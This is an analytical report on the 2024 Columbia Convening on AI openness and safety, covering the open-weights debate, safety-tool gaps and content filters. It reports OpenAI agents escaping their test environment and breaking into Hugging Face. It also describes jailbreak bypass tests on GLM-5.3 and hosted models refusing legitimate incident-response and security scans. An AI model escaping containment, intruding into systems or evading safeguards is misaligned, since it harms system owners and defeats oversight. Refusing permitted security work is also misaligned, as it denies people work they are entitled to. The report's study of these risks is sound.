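# The second Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety (San Francisco, November 2024)

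## The meeting and how its report was made

The Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety was a one-day meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics hosted more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy people to ask how open AI models, and open tools for controlling them, could make AI safer. The official proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. They contain a research agenda, a survey of the safety tools available to people who build on open models, and a comparison of content safety filters, the software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system.

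### The dispute over open weights

Training an AI model produces a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code used to train the model. People who download it can retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter the requests, keep logs and close accounts.

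Researchers disagree about how much danger this difference creates. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), some see openness as a main driver of threats such as disinformation and non-consensual intimate imagery, and want to restrict access to open models. Others reply that a wider range of governance tools would do more about the marginal risk and would keep the benefits of openness. Marginal risk is the harm that an open model adds to what people could already do without it. Withholding weights prevents very little harm if a fraudster can get the same help from a closed model, but a good deal if the safeguards on closed models stop the fraudster.

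The answer depends on how capable the models are, so evidence soon becomes outdated. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) cites the leak of the weights of Meta's language model Llama, after which many of the feared harms did not occur. This evidence is fair for Llama but weak for models several generations stronger.

The dispute continues. In July 2026, according to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, OpenAI agents left their testing environment and broke into outside systems, including the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Hugging Face could not contain the intrusion with closed American models, so it used a Chinese open-weight one. Dozens of technology companies then signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open models prematurely. In a 2026 text, the G7 countries acknowledged large benefits from openness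 in AI, along with dual-use concerns, security vulnerabilities and supply-chain risks.

### The 2023 letter and the first convening

The organisers had publicly supported openness in AI in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Camille François of Columbia and Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla drafted an open letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which 1,821 people signed. Its best-known line calls openness "an antidote, not a poison".

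The signatories qualified that line, granting that malicious actors can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have repeatedly made technology safer, but they gave no examples. They also said they disagreed among themselves about how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so signing the statement doesn't show that someone supported releasing every model. Some signatories had a commercial stake, including Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Yann LeCun of Meta, who both worked for companies that release open-weight models.

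The letter did not settle what "open" means for a system that consists of much more than code. Mozilla and Columbia discussed this question at the first Columbia Convening, on 29 February 2024, which Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) describes as a meeting of over 40 scholars and practitioners. The resulting framework treats openness component by component. Basdevant and colleagues distinguish datasets, code and weights within the model, each with its own parts. Around the model they place the infrastructure it runs on and the product users see. Any of these components can have documentation, licences and safeguards.

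The framework helps distinguish between two content safety filters from the later proceedings that are both called open. Meta offers only the weights of Llama Guard 3, under its own licence. The developers of WildGuard released its weights, training dataset and documentation under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Outsiders can therefore inspect WildGuard's training examples to look for the cause of a mistake, which they cannot do with Llama Guard 3. The framework describes openness without setting a minimum that developers must meet before using the word.

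Basdevant and colleagues also insisted that nobody can judge safety from the model alone, because much depends on where and how people deploy it. The November convening started from that point, which explains two word choices in the proceedings. François and colleagues use "openness" broadly, to cover transparent weights, tools that work together, and public governance. They write "open" rather than "open source" to include models whose developers publish the weights and withhold the rest. The broad use of "openness" has the drawback of combining separate questions, since a person can favour open safety tools and still oppose the release of powerful weights.

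The proceedings are mainly for system developers, meaning people who build an application on an existing model, rather than the company that trained it. For example, a firm that makes a medical transcription product from a downloaded model has to find, test and connect safeguards itself, such as filters on input and output. A rented closed model would usually have come with some of these built in.

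### Six weeks, one day and six months

A working group spent six weeks preparing for the convening and wrote a 40-page background paper to frame the discussion. Alix Dunn of Computer Says Maybe facilitated the meeting. Participants matched harms to technical remedies, looked for gaps in the available tools and discussed what keeps developers from adopting them. In the sessions on agents (AI systems that take actions for a user), they worked through everyday cases such as choosing a babysitter.

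Mozilla's summary of the discussions, *A different take on AI safety* (2024), appeared on 19 December. The authors revised the full text in April 2025 to reflect what had changed, and published it in June. Some passages therefore date from after the meeting. The pages on web agents, for instance, cover Operator, which OpenAI launched in January 2025.

François and colleagues write in their abstract that they "find" openness can enhance safety. They base this on a reading of the literature, an inventory of tools and the judgement of the people involved. Nobody ran an experiment or measured whether a system built with open tools causes less harm than one built with closed tools. The paper also does not report a vote or any other count of how many participants supported a given recommendation.

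It is also a little unclear who endorses the text. Its summary includes thanks to twelve working-group members, but the participant list that Mozilla published with the December readout marks sixteen. Thirteen remain even without the three lead authors, François, Ludovic Péran and Bdeir. The twenty authors of the proceedings are those sixteen people and four more participants. The summary also describes the wider group as co-authors, yet 28 participants appear only in the acknowledgements, so it would be unsafe to cite any of them as endorsing a particular claim.

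### Who was in the room

The published participant list has 51 names, including the facilitator and Mozilla's own staff. Two people came from Meta and one each from Google DeepMind, Mistral, Cohere and NVIDIA. Others came from open-source organizations, including Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, Common Crawl (which collects web data) and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models. Academics came from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and several other universities, and civil society groups included the AI Now Institute, Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Three participants held government posts: Guillaume Avrin, France's national coordinator for AI; Robert Reich, a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute; and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large.

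The list includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and nobody from a Chinese developer. The absence of Chinese developers looks more significant now than it did then, because Hugging Face used a Chinese developer's model in 2026. The list also includes nobody from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the case for restriction that Basdevant and colleagues cite. It includes no patient group, trade union or child-protection charity, although public participation and child sexual abuse material were both on the programme.

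Many participants already knew one another's views. Nine of the 51 belonged to the two host organisations, fifteen had attended the first convening, and at least thirteen had signed the 2023 letter. This made the group well suited to developing a programme but poorly suited to testing whether its premise was right. Participants were still willing to raise awkward subjects. They pressed the subject of military AI, which the hosts' announcement had left out, and the proceedings list Meta among the companies offering their products for US national security, even though a Meta product director was among the authors.

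### The five tracks

The day before the meeting, François, Bdeir and Péran (2024), in *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety*, announced five tracks for the discussion:

1. **Harm taxonomies.** What is missing from the lists that sort AI harms into categories, and from the notions of safety that governments and large companies promote?
2. **Safety tools.** Which tools exist for people building on open models, and where are the gaps?
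3. **Content safety filters.** What should the next filters be able to do, and what would it take to build them?
4. **Agents.** What counts as an agent, and what do developers need in order to build safe ones?
5. **Participatory input.** At which points in building and running an AI system can affected communities and the public contribute?

The research agenda of June 2025 has the same five headings in a different order. So the organisers and the working group had chosen these priorities beforehand, and the participants supplied the content at the meeting but did not choose the priorities by comparing them with others.

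### The road to Paris

The convening also had a diplomatic purpose. It took place in San Francisco on the eve of the first meeting there of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. TIME reported that the network's meeting brought together government institutes from nine countries and the European Commission. The convening was also an official event on the "road to" the AI Action Summit, which France would host on 10 and 11 February 2025, following earlier summits at Bletchley Park and, in 2024, in Seoul.

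In its readout, Mozilla thanks the summit for co-sponsoring the convening and the French minister for artificial intelligence for giving the closing remarks. The minister, Clara Chappaz, was in San Francisco that week, according to Axios' *France stakes its place as an AI hub* (2024). She told journalists there that a meeting of heads of government in Paris would miss the point if it covered only safety, and that it should also cover fair access to the technology and its environmental impact.

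The convening's effect on the Paris summit is much harder to establish. In the announcement, François and colleagues promised that its conclusions would "directly shape" the summit's agenda and actions. The proceedings later claimed that the work had "informed relevant parts" of the summit, without specifying which parts.

The main summit documents do not mention the convening, though they support openness and safety in AI. The leaders' statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), refers to solutions "focusing on open AI models" and makes it a priority that AI be open as well as safe. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls for open technical solutions for safety that everyone can use. The official "Road to the Summit" label proves little in itself, because outside organisers could propose events for the series, which included about 100 events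 according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). No summit document found so far credits the convening with an effect, so the claim rests on the word of the people who made it.

A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that France had settled on openness before the San Francisco meeting. In July 2024, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) described a French vision built on openness and innovation, which had given lower priority to the risks of misuse and loss of control. The two groups also overlapped. Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for the summit, had signed the 2023 letter, as had Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister at the time. Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public interest AI, had attended the first convening. Those ties make it plausible that officials in Paris listened to the convening's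 organisers, but they also mean that the summit could have used the same language even without the November meeting.

OpenUK's *AI Action Summit* (2025), a report by a British open-technology body, has the clearest outside mention of the Columbia Convening, listing it among the work on AI openness that preceded the summit. It also covers the Paris launch of ROOST, an organisation that Columbia and Mozilla helped to start and that builds open-source safety tools. Ten countries later adopted a charter on AI in the public interest. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Paris Charter on Artificial Intelligence in the public interest was adopted*, the charter encourages openness and democratic participation.

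*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects to the change of emphasis and criticises the French hosts for sidelining the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. The hosts' programme also included no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit.

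## What the report means by safety, and its case for openness

François and colleagues take their definition of safety from fields such as healthcare and energy, where it means the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does. People who argue about open models often mean different things by the word. Some AI researchers mean preventing accidents, and others mean alignment, the attempt to make a system pursue the goals and values its designers intend. François and colleagues find both meanings too narrow.

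This definition can only be applied to a model in a particular use. The same language model could draft quiz questions for a school and summarise patient records for a hospital, where errors at a rate a teacher would tolerate could kill a patient. Developers must therefore name the use before deciding how much risk is acceptable. Strictly speaking, any threshold above zero contradicts the "absence" of harm, because it allows some. In practice the thresholds matter more than the definition, and François and colleagues leave developers to set them with help from outsiders.

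The proceedings also distinguish hazard, risk and harm. A hazard is a source of possible harm, a risk is the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome, and a harm is the bad outcome itself. If a hospital transcribes consultations with software that sometimes invents sentences, the inventing is the hazard. The risk is how likely an invented sentence is to mislead a doctor and how serious the consequences could be. A patient getting the wrong drug as a result would be the harm. The distinction helps assign responsibility, because the software company can reduce the inventing but only the hospital can make doctors check the records. However, the proceedings use the terms inconsistently, listing child safety and privacy as "risk categories" in one table and under "hazard description" in others.

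Even when an AI system's use is fixed, someone has to decide whose safety counts. François and colleagues compare this with car safety. American manufacturing standards have focused on the driver, while standards elsewhere also protect pedestrians, and a standard can make special provision for small children or disabled passengers. A bigger car may appeal to its buyer but endanger other road users. It isn't obvious whether exhaust fumes are a car safety issue. AI developers likewise have to choose which people and surroundings to consider, and which parts of their design to treat as possible causes of harm.

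### What harm taxonomies leave out

François and colleagues want harm taxonomies to cover people affected by AI systems they don't use, such as a benefits claimant who may never see the software that helps decide whether they get any money. Most discussion of AI safety concerns the person who types the request or reads the answer, who in this example is a civil servant. François and colleagues name means-testing, policing, warfare and climate change as areas of serious harm that categories such as bias and harmful output don't cover. They also concede that the taxonomies they use probably over-represent developers' views.

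François and colleagues are most critical of military use. Anthropic and OpenAI, like Meta, have offered their products for US national security. François and colleagues say nobody can prevent the personal data in these models from being used for intelligence and targeting. They cite Gospel and Lavender, targeting systems that Israel used in Gaza, and blame them for many civilian deaths. They acknowledge that these systems are not foundation models, the large general-purpose models that the convening discussed. The example is therefore weaker evidence about language models than about error-prone targeting in general.

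Other products do harm because they don't work. The proceedings mention faulty translations at borders, transcription software that invented medical treatments, and a search engine that recommended putting glue on pizza. These failures often affect people who never chose the product and have trouble contesting the result. A content filter would miss most of them, since a mistranslated asylum claim, for example, contains nothing offensive.

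François and colleagues propose traceability, which means tracking and documenting everything that goes into a system during its development, including data sources and human labour. Engineers already do this for safety-critical systems. Without such records, nobody can easily find where a problem entered if an attacker plants material in training data collected from the web, or gives a model hidden behaviour that appears only later.

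François and colleagues describe traceability as closely aligned with openness, but they accept that auditors could trace the development of a closed model. An open-weight model may also come with no record of its training data. Traceability alone would not help the benefit claimant, because a thoroughly documented algorithm can still apply an unjust rule.

### What the proceedings cover

The report's scope is much narrower than its definition of safety. François and colleagues sort harms by the intentions of the builder and the user. They liken a system built for harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can misuse deliberately or handle carelessly. They concentrate on unintended harm and on misuse by people with little skill, because developers who build on open models are already concerned about these.

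| | In scope | Out of scope or left for later |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and skill | Unintended harm; deliberate misuse by low-skilled users | Deliberate attacks by skilled, motivated adversaries |
| Attacks on the model | Simple jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) | Data poisoning; backdoors (hidden triggers in a model) |
| Stage of development | Post-training: tuning, filtering, evaluation, monitoring | Pre-training, except removing child sexual abuse material from image datasets |
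| Kind of harm | Child safety, content safety, discrimination, privacy, basic attacks on models | Effects on work, education, creativity, the information ecosystem, the environment and the financial system |

François and colleagues also set aside most questions of accountability and redress. Products that fail because a company released them too early are a borderline case, because they count unsuitable deployment as a form of unintended harm, which is in scope, but list such failures among the subjects for further research. In effect, they omit much of what they criticise taxonomies for leaving out. They admit that their focus left known harms unaddressed, and say they took the omissions into account in the research agenda.

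The scope is a bigger problem for the argument about openness. People who want to restrict open weights worry a great deal about capable attackers, whom the proceedings mostly exclude. François and colleagues answer that public debate has neglected casual abuse and careless deployment, which they say account for many of today's most pressing risks. Their footnote cites research on how poorly safety evaluations cover ethical and social risks. That research supports the complaint about neglect, but it doesn't measure how much harm comes from carelessness and how much from attackers. Even if the complaint is right, openness could help criminals as well as careful users such as hospitals.

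### The argument that openness helps safety

The positive case for openness takes up little more than a page of the proceedings. Its simplest premise is that outsiders can inspect an open model. With the weights, researchers can look for internal patterns that correspond to particular concepts, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides tools for doing this on the open-weight model Gemma 2. Even partial access helps people who test content filters. They can use the probability behind each verdict to see how many more harmful messages a stricter threshold would catch and how many harmless ones it would block. The closed services that François and colleagues mention, such as GPT-4, did not provide the probabilities needed for this.

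Being allowed to look inside a model doesn't guarantee that anyone will find or fix its faults. Defenders of open models compare them with Linux, the operating system whose flaws a large community finds and patches, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of Linux code, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, does rely on open weights for some of its safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A company could give vetted researchers similar access without publishing the weights, so the ability to inspect a model is a better argument for research access than for public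 release.

Another premise is that developers who run a model themselves control its safeguards and are not exposed to unannounced changes. If a firm spends weeks testing its transcription product on a hosted model, an update by the provider could make those tests useless. AISI counts this stability among the benefits of open weights.

But everyone else who downloads the model gets the same control. They can run it without the request filters, monitoring and account bans of a hosted service. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is part of the weights, but further training can often reverse it easily. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI warned that people who host such a model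 themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks.

Copies of a released model keep circulating and running on private machines that nobody monitors, which is why AISI calls the risk from dangerous open-weight models "persistent and irreversible". Some researchers are trying to build models that resist tampering, but a preprint reported in *Media Monitor* found that no current method withstands every attack.

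A defender of the proceedings could fairly reply that a hospital has no reason to strip the safeguards from its own product. That reply doesn't cover the low-skilled misuse that the proceedings include, because one skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

François and colleagues also expect openness to let communities adapt safeguards to their own language and circumstances. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, explain why this may not happen. They imagine an organisation that releases a language model for a minority dialect, with weights, code, training data, documentation and a permissive licence, in the hope that local teachers and civic institutions will adapt it. But the speakers may not be able to afford the computing power, or may not know that "open source" means they can change the model. Someone else may own the dataset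 and stop releasing new versions. Or local institutions may adapt the model successfully but lack the money and staff to maintain it, and so depend on the original developer again.

Paris and Rismani conclude that the properties of a release, such as its licence, are separate from what people can actually do with it and from the effects they hope for. They base this on system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and institutions. Their objection is to frameworks for assessing openness, including the one from the first Columbia Convening. It is hard for François and colleagues to reject, since they reason about safety in much the same way. The dialect scenario is fictional, so it shows how openness can fail but not how often. The proceedings already call for public participation as well as open tools, which partly meets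 the objection.

François and colleagues find a precedent in computer security, where specialists have long published tools that can help attackers as well as defenders. They quote Jack Cable and Aeva Black of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who wrote that the security community generally thinks the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm, partly because attackers will often get such tools anyway. In Hall's 2026 article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica similarly doubts that American restrictions could stop capable AI models from spreading.

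In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes the bolder claim that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and opposes open-sourcing dangerous capabilities. Papadatos argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's claim is only true for organisations that install such systems, and hospitals with old software and few security staff are the least likely to do so. The precedent also depends on timing, because even if attackers eventually get every tool, a delay of several months gives defenders a chance to fix the flaws first.

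The last premise is that safety depends at least as much on the system as on the model. François and colleagues cite an essay for this premise by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the proceedings. The growth of agents has strengthened this view. Hall quotes the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, who says much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model act on files or run code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face points to the permissions an agent receives and how isolated its environment is.

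This premise, however, mainly supports giving developers better safety tools, which the proceedings recommend. It is a much weaker reason to release powerful weights, because the provider of a hosted model controls much of the system around it and can build in monitoring, while a criminal who downloads a model builds that system and can leave monitoring out. Some defences remain, since a bank can still question a suspicious transfer whichever model helped to arrange it.

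### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what they had done. Its team first tried hosted models, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The attack data and the credentials in it also stayed in-house.

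This is direct evidence for the premise about control, because an organisation with a legitimate purpose needed to decide for itself what its model would refuse. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar case in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the company's team, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker.

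There are ways around such refusals other than public release. Some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, Foerster told Hall, and they could approve incident responders in advance. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The permissiveness that helped its investigators can also help attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, which are methods or programs for taking advantage of a software flaw. The intrusion came from closed models, which shows that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee that a company controls what its model does, but it doesn't show that open models would have been safer.

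### The dispute over GLM-5.3

AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the gap between models than of the chances that a real attack would succeed.

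A later estimate does not show that the gap has kept shrinking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models, though on a different index. These measurements mostly concern the skilled attacks that the proceedings exclude. But they are relevant to the precedent from security tools because they suggest that attackers will get comparable models and that defenders have about half a year to prepare.

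Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. In the company's own tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known security flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. In a news agency story by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly delayed open weights for safety reasons. Z.ai had also added refusal training, request screening and monitoring, but people running their own copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

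On 29 September, Anthropic published its criticism in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledged that it can also help defenders. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells closed models and had released its own comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders. But CAISI, which does not sell AI models, also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

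By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the first convening's framework, thought this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of attribution is fairly weak evidence, because victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face, for example, didn't know at first which model had attacked it.

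Three weeks later Lambert was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) responded to a run of critical software flaws that people had started calling "Black October", and wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. The disclosure of many flaws doesn't show whether attackers used them, or whether open or closed models found them.

Most of this dispute lies outside the proceedings' scope, and none of it tests whether open tools help a careful developer avoid unintended harm, such as an invented line in a medical record. Anthropic's bypass tests fall within the scope because François and colleagues explicitly include simple jailbreaks. The dispute also makes it harder to distinguish skilled from unskilled users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers in October used GLM-5.3 to turn public Firefox security fixes that had not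 yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. If a model can supply the expertise, a low-skilled user can attempt an attack that, under the proceedings' distinction, would have required a skilled one. Professional researchers ran that test, so it remains unclear whether a novice could do the same.

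## The survey of open-source safety tools and its gaps

Many developers already build products on open models and have to find their own safeguards. François and colleagues surveyed the available tools and arranged them in a grid. The rows are five hazards: harm to children, other unsafe content, bias, loss of privacy, and simple attacks on the model such as jailbreaks. The columns are five stages of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its main training. The stages are collecting or generating data, tuning the model on it, filtering inputs and outputs, evaluating the system, and monitoring it in use.

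Each cell in the grid lists the tools for one hazard at one stage, and most hazards also have a list of gaps. An empty cell can mean either that no tool exists or that the working group did not find one. The grid contains mostly open tools and some closed ones that work with open models. It does not try to cover skilled attacks.

### Child safety

François and colleagues treat child sexual abuse material (CSAM) separately from other unsafe content because possessing or sharing it is illegal in many countries. A developer can test a hate speech filter on collected examples, but collecting CSAM to test a filter could be a crime.

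The best-known filters in this row rely on hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Once a child-protection organisation has confirmed that an image is CSAM, it can add the image's hash to a database. A website can then check uploads against the database without holding the images. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way.

New photographs and newly generated images have no entry in the database, so hash matching is a poor check on image generators, whose output is nearly all new. Developers also need permission to use the databases, and the tools can be difficult to run at scale because they were designed for social media. The list of gaps describes the existing filters as hash algorithms, but one filter in the same row, from the volunteer image-generation network AI Horde, uses image-recognition models instead.

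The working group found less for the other stages. It identified three datasets, all in English. Two consist of chats involving sexual predators. The third, which the child-safety organisation Thorn shares only with people it approves, is a set of prompts known to produce abuse images. The group listed nothing for tuning, and no open benchmark existed for testing a model specifically on child safety. François and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to the lack of a clear safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who handle such material to prevent abuse.

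The Crime and Policing Act, which became British law on 29 April 2026, gives ministers the power to authorise tests of whether an AI model can produce CSAM. Hanson (2025), the responsible Home Office minister, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were legally blocked from such testing, or faced significant legal risk if they tried, so they could not find out when their safeguards failed. Technology firms and child-safety charities could both become testers, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

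Authorised testers may need this protection more than before, because the Act also makes it a crime to possess a model optimised to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). But the testing defence depends on regulations that Parliament has to approve, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*. Only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The defence also would not fill the whole gap in the survey. It covers offences that an authorised person commits during testing, but would not by itself allow researchers to publish a shared test set.

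### The other four hazards

| Hazard | Examples of tools | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Llama Guard (filter), HarmBench (automated attack tests) | Filters mainly cover English text in chatbots; most evaluations use fixed, single prompts instead of conversations |
| Bias | Winogender (test sentences), Fairness Indicators (comparison between groups) | No list of gaps; the cells for tuning, filtering and monitoring are empty |
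| Privacy | Presidio (finds and masks names, card numbers and similar details) | No benchmark for how well models protect personal information |
| Attacks on the model | JailbreakBench (attack and defence tests), Prompt Guard (filter) | Few datasets outside English; defences at the training stage are weak and mostly research prototypes |

Bias is the weakest part of the survey. Several of the datasets test for stereotypes in English sentences. Winogender, for example, tests whether a model understands a sentence equally well when only the gender of a pronoun is changed. A model could pass this test and still help a benefits office turn down eligible people from one ethnic group. Fairness Indicators comes closer to detecting this kind of harm because it compares results between groups, but the grid has no tool for correcting the differences it finds. This is an odd omission, because the paper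 criticises other taxonomies for neglecting people who are subject to automated decisions.

### How content filters work

Content safety filters can check a user's message before the model receives it (input filters) or the model's answer before the user sees it (output filters). Input filters often look for jailbreaks and other attempts to get around the rules. Output filters can catch harmful answers to requests that look innocent.

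This is online filtering, which happens while the system is in use, so the filter has to be fast. Developers can also use filters offline, when a delay matters less, for example to remove personal data from a training set, pick out hostile prompts from old logs to use as tests, or search a model's past answers for problems. François and colleagues suggest running a small filter such as Llama Guard 1B (1 billion parameters) online and a large one such as ShieldGemma 27B (27 billion) offline. Using the small one for both jobs would be cheaper, but it would miss the same messages in the logs that it missed in live use.

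Every filter lets some harmful messages through and blocks some harmless ones. When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages that even a seemingly accurate filter flags can be harmless. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 1%, or 1,000, are harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It catches 900 harmful messages and misses 100, but it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged messages are harmful, which gives a precision of about 15%.

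Many filters give each message a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. In the same invented example, moving the threshold might have these effects:

| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmful messages missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 97%, wrongly flags 12% | 970 | 30 | 11,880 | 8% |
| Medium: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
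| High: catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 800 | 200 | 990 | 45% |

No threshold is best for every product. A service for young children might accept the low threshold and pay people to review nearly 13,000 messages. For a tool that answers doctors' questions about drug doses, thousands of needless refusals could themselves be dangerous.

Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. If half of the 100,000 messages were harmful, the medium threshold would produce 45,000 correct flags and 2,500 false alarms, a precision of 95%. Test sets often contain far more harmful material than real traffic, so a tool may be less precise in a developer's own product than in testing. OpenAI gives a similar warning in the documentation for a CSAM classifier it released in November 2026, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

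An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Early versions of Perspective API, Google's service for scoring online comments, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". Those words had often appeared in abusive comments in the training data, so the classifier learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. A classifier with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could therefore have a much higher rate for people discussing their own religion or sexuality.

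Filters have other drawbacks. They use memory, which is scarce on a cheap phone, and both the filter and the main model may need retraining as users' language changes. Many chatbots give a standard refusal when a filter blocks something. François and colleagues warn that this can be harmful in a high-risk situation, as it might be for someone asking for help during a mental health crisis.

### The comparison of twenty filters

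François and colleagues compared 20 filters by type, languages, licence, size and several other features. The 20 include four versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of ShieldGemma, so there are fewer than 20 separate products. Thirteen filters work only in English. Only one, a version of Llama Guard 3, accepts images as well as text, and none accepts audio or video.

Only two of the 20 filters in the table, NeMo Guardrails and Guidance AI, explain their decisions. Both are software packages that developers use to write their own rules, so none of the trained classifiers does. Developers can customise 13 of the 20, but the makers released the training data for only four.

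From this comparison and the views of developers, François and colleagues drew up five requests for future filters:

1. **A practical guide.** Developers struggle to choose policies and tools that suit their product, language and jurisdiction, and want a "cookbook" for doing so.
2. **More modalities.** Filters should handle speech, video and combinations of media, as well as the actions of agents.
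3. **More languages.** Most filters built on language models lag behind older classifiers such as Perspective API, which covers 18 languages.
4. **More control.** Developers want to adjust thresholds, write their own policies and make exceptions. Google researchers had shown one way to do this, by tuning a language model on a few hundred examples.
5. **More transparency.** Developers often can't tell why a filter blocked a particular message. Models that give reasons for their ratings might help.

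The requests are sensible, but some of them conflict. A filter that writes out its reasons will usually take longer than one that returns a score, and giving developers more control over the threshold also gives them more chances to set it badly. François and colleagues discuss speed as a general problem but don't propose how to balance it against explanation.

### How reliable the survey is

The working group listed tools without testing them. In the comparison's performance column, 14 of the 20 entries refer readers to the maker's model card, a document describing how a model works and how well it did in tests. Two refer to a paper, one has only the words "Low Latency", and three have no information. Makers choose their own test sets, so the figures in different model cards may not be comparable. The survey can therefore help a developer find a filter, but not decide which one works best.

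François and colleagues accept that their survey of tools needs more vetting. They cite World Privacy Forum research, which found that many tools in a similar OECD catalogue used faulty or discredited methods to measure qualities such as fairness.

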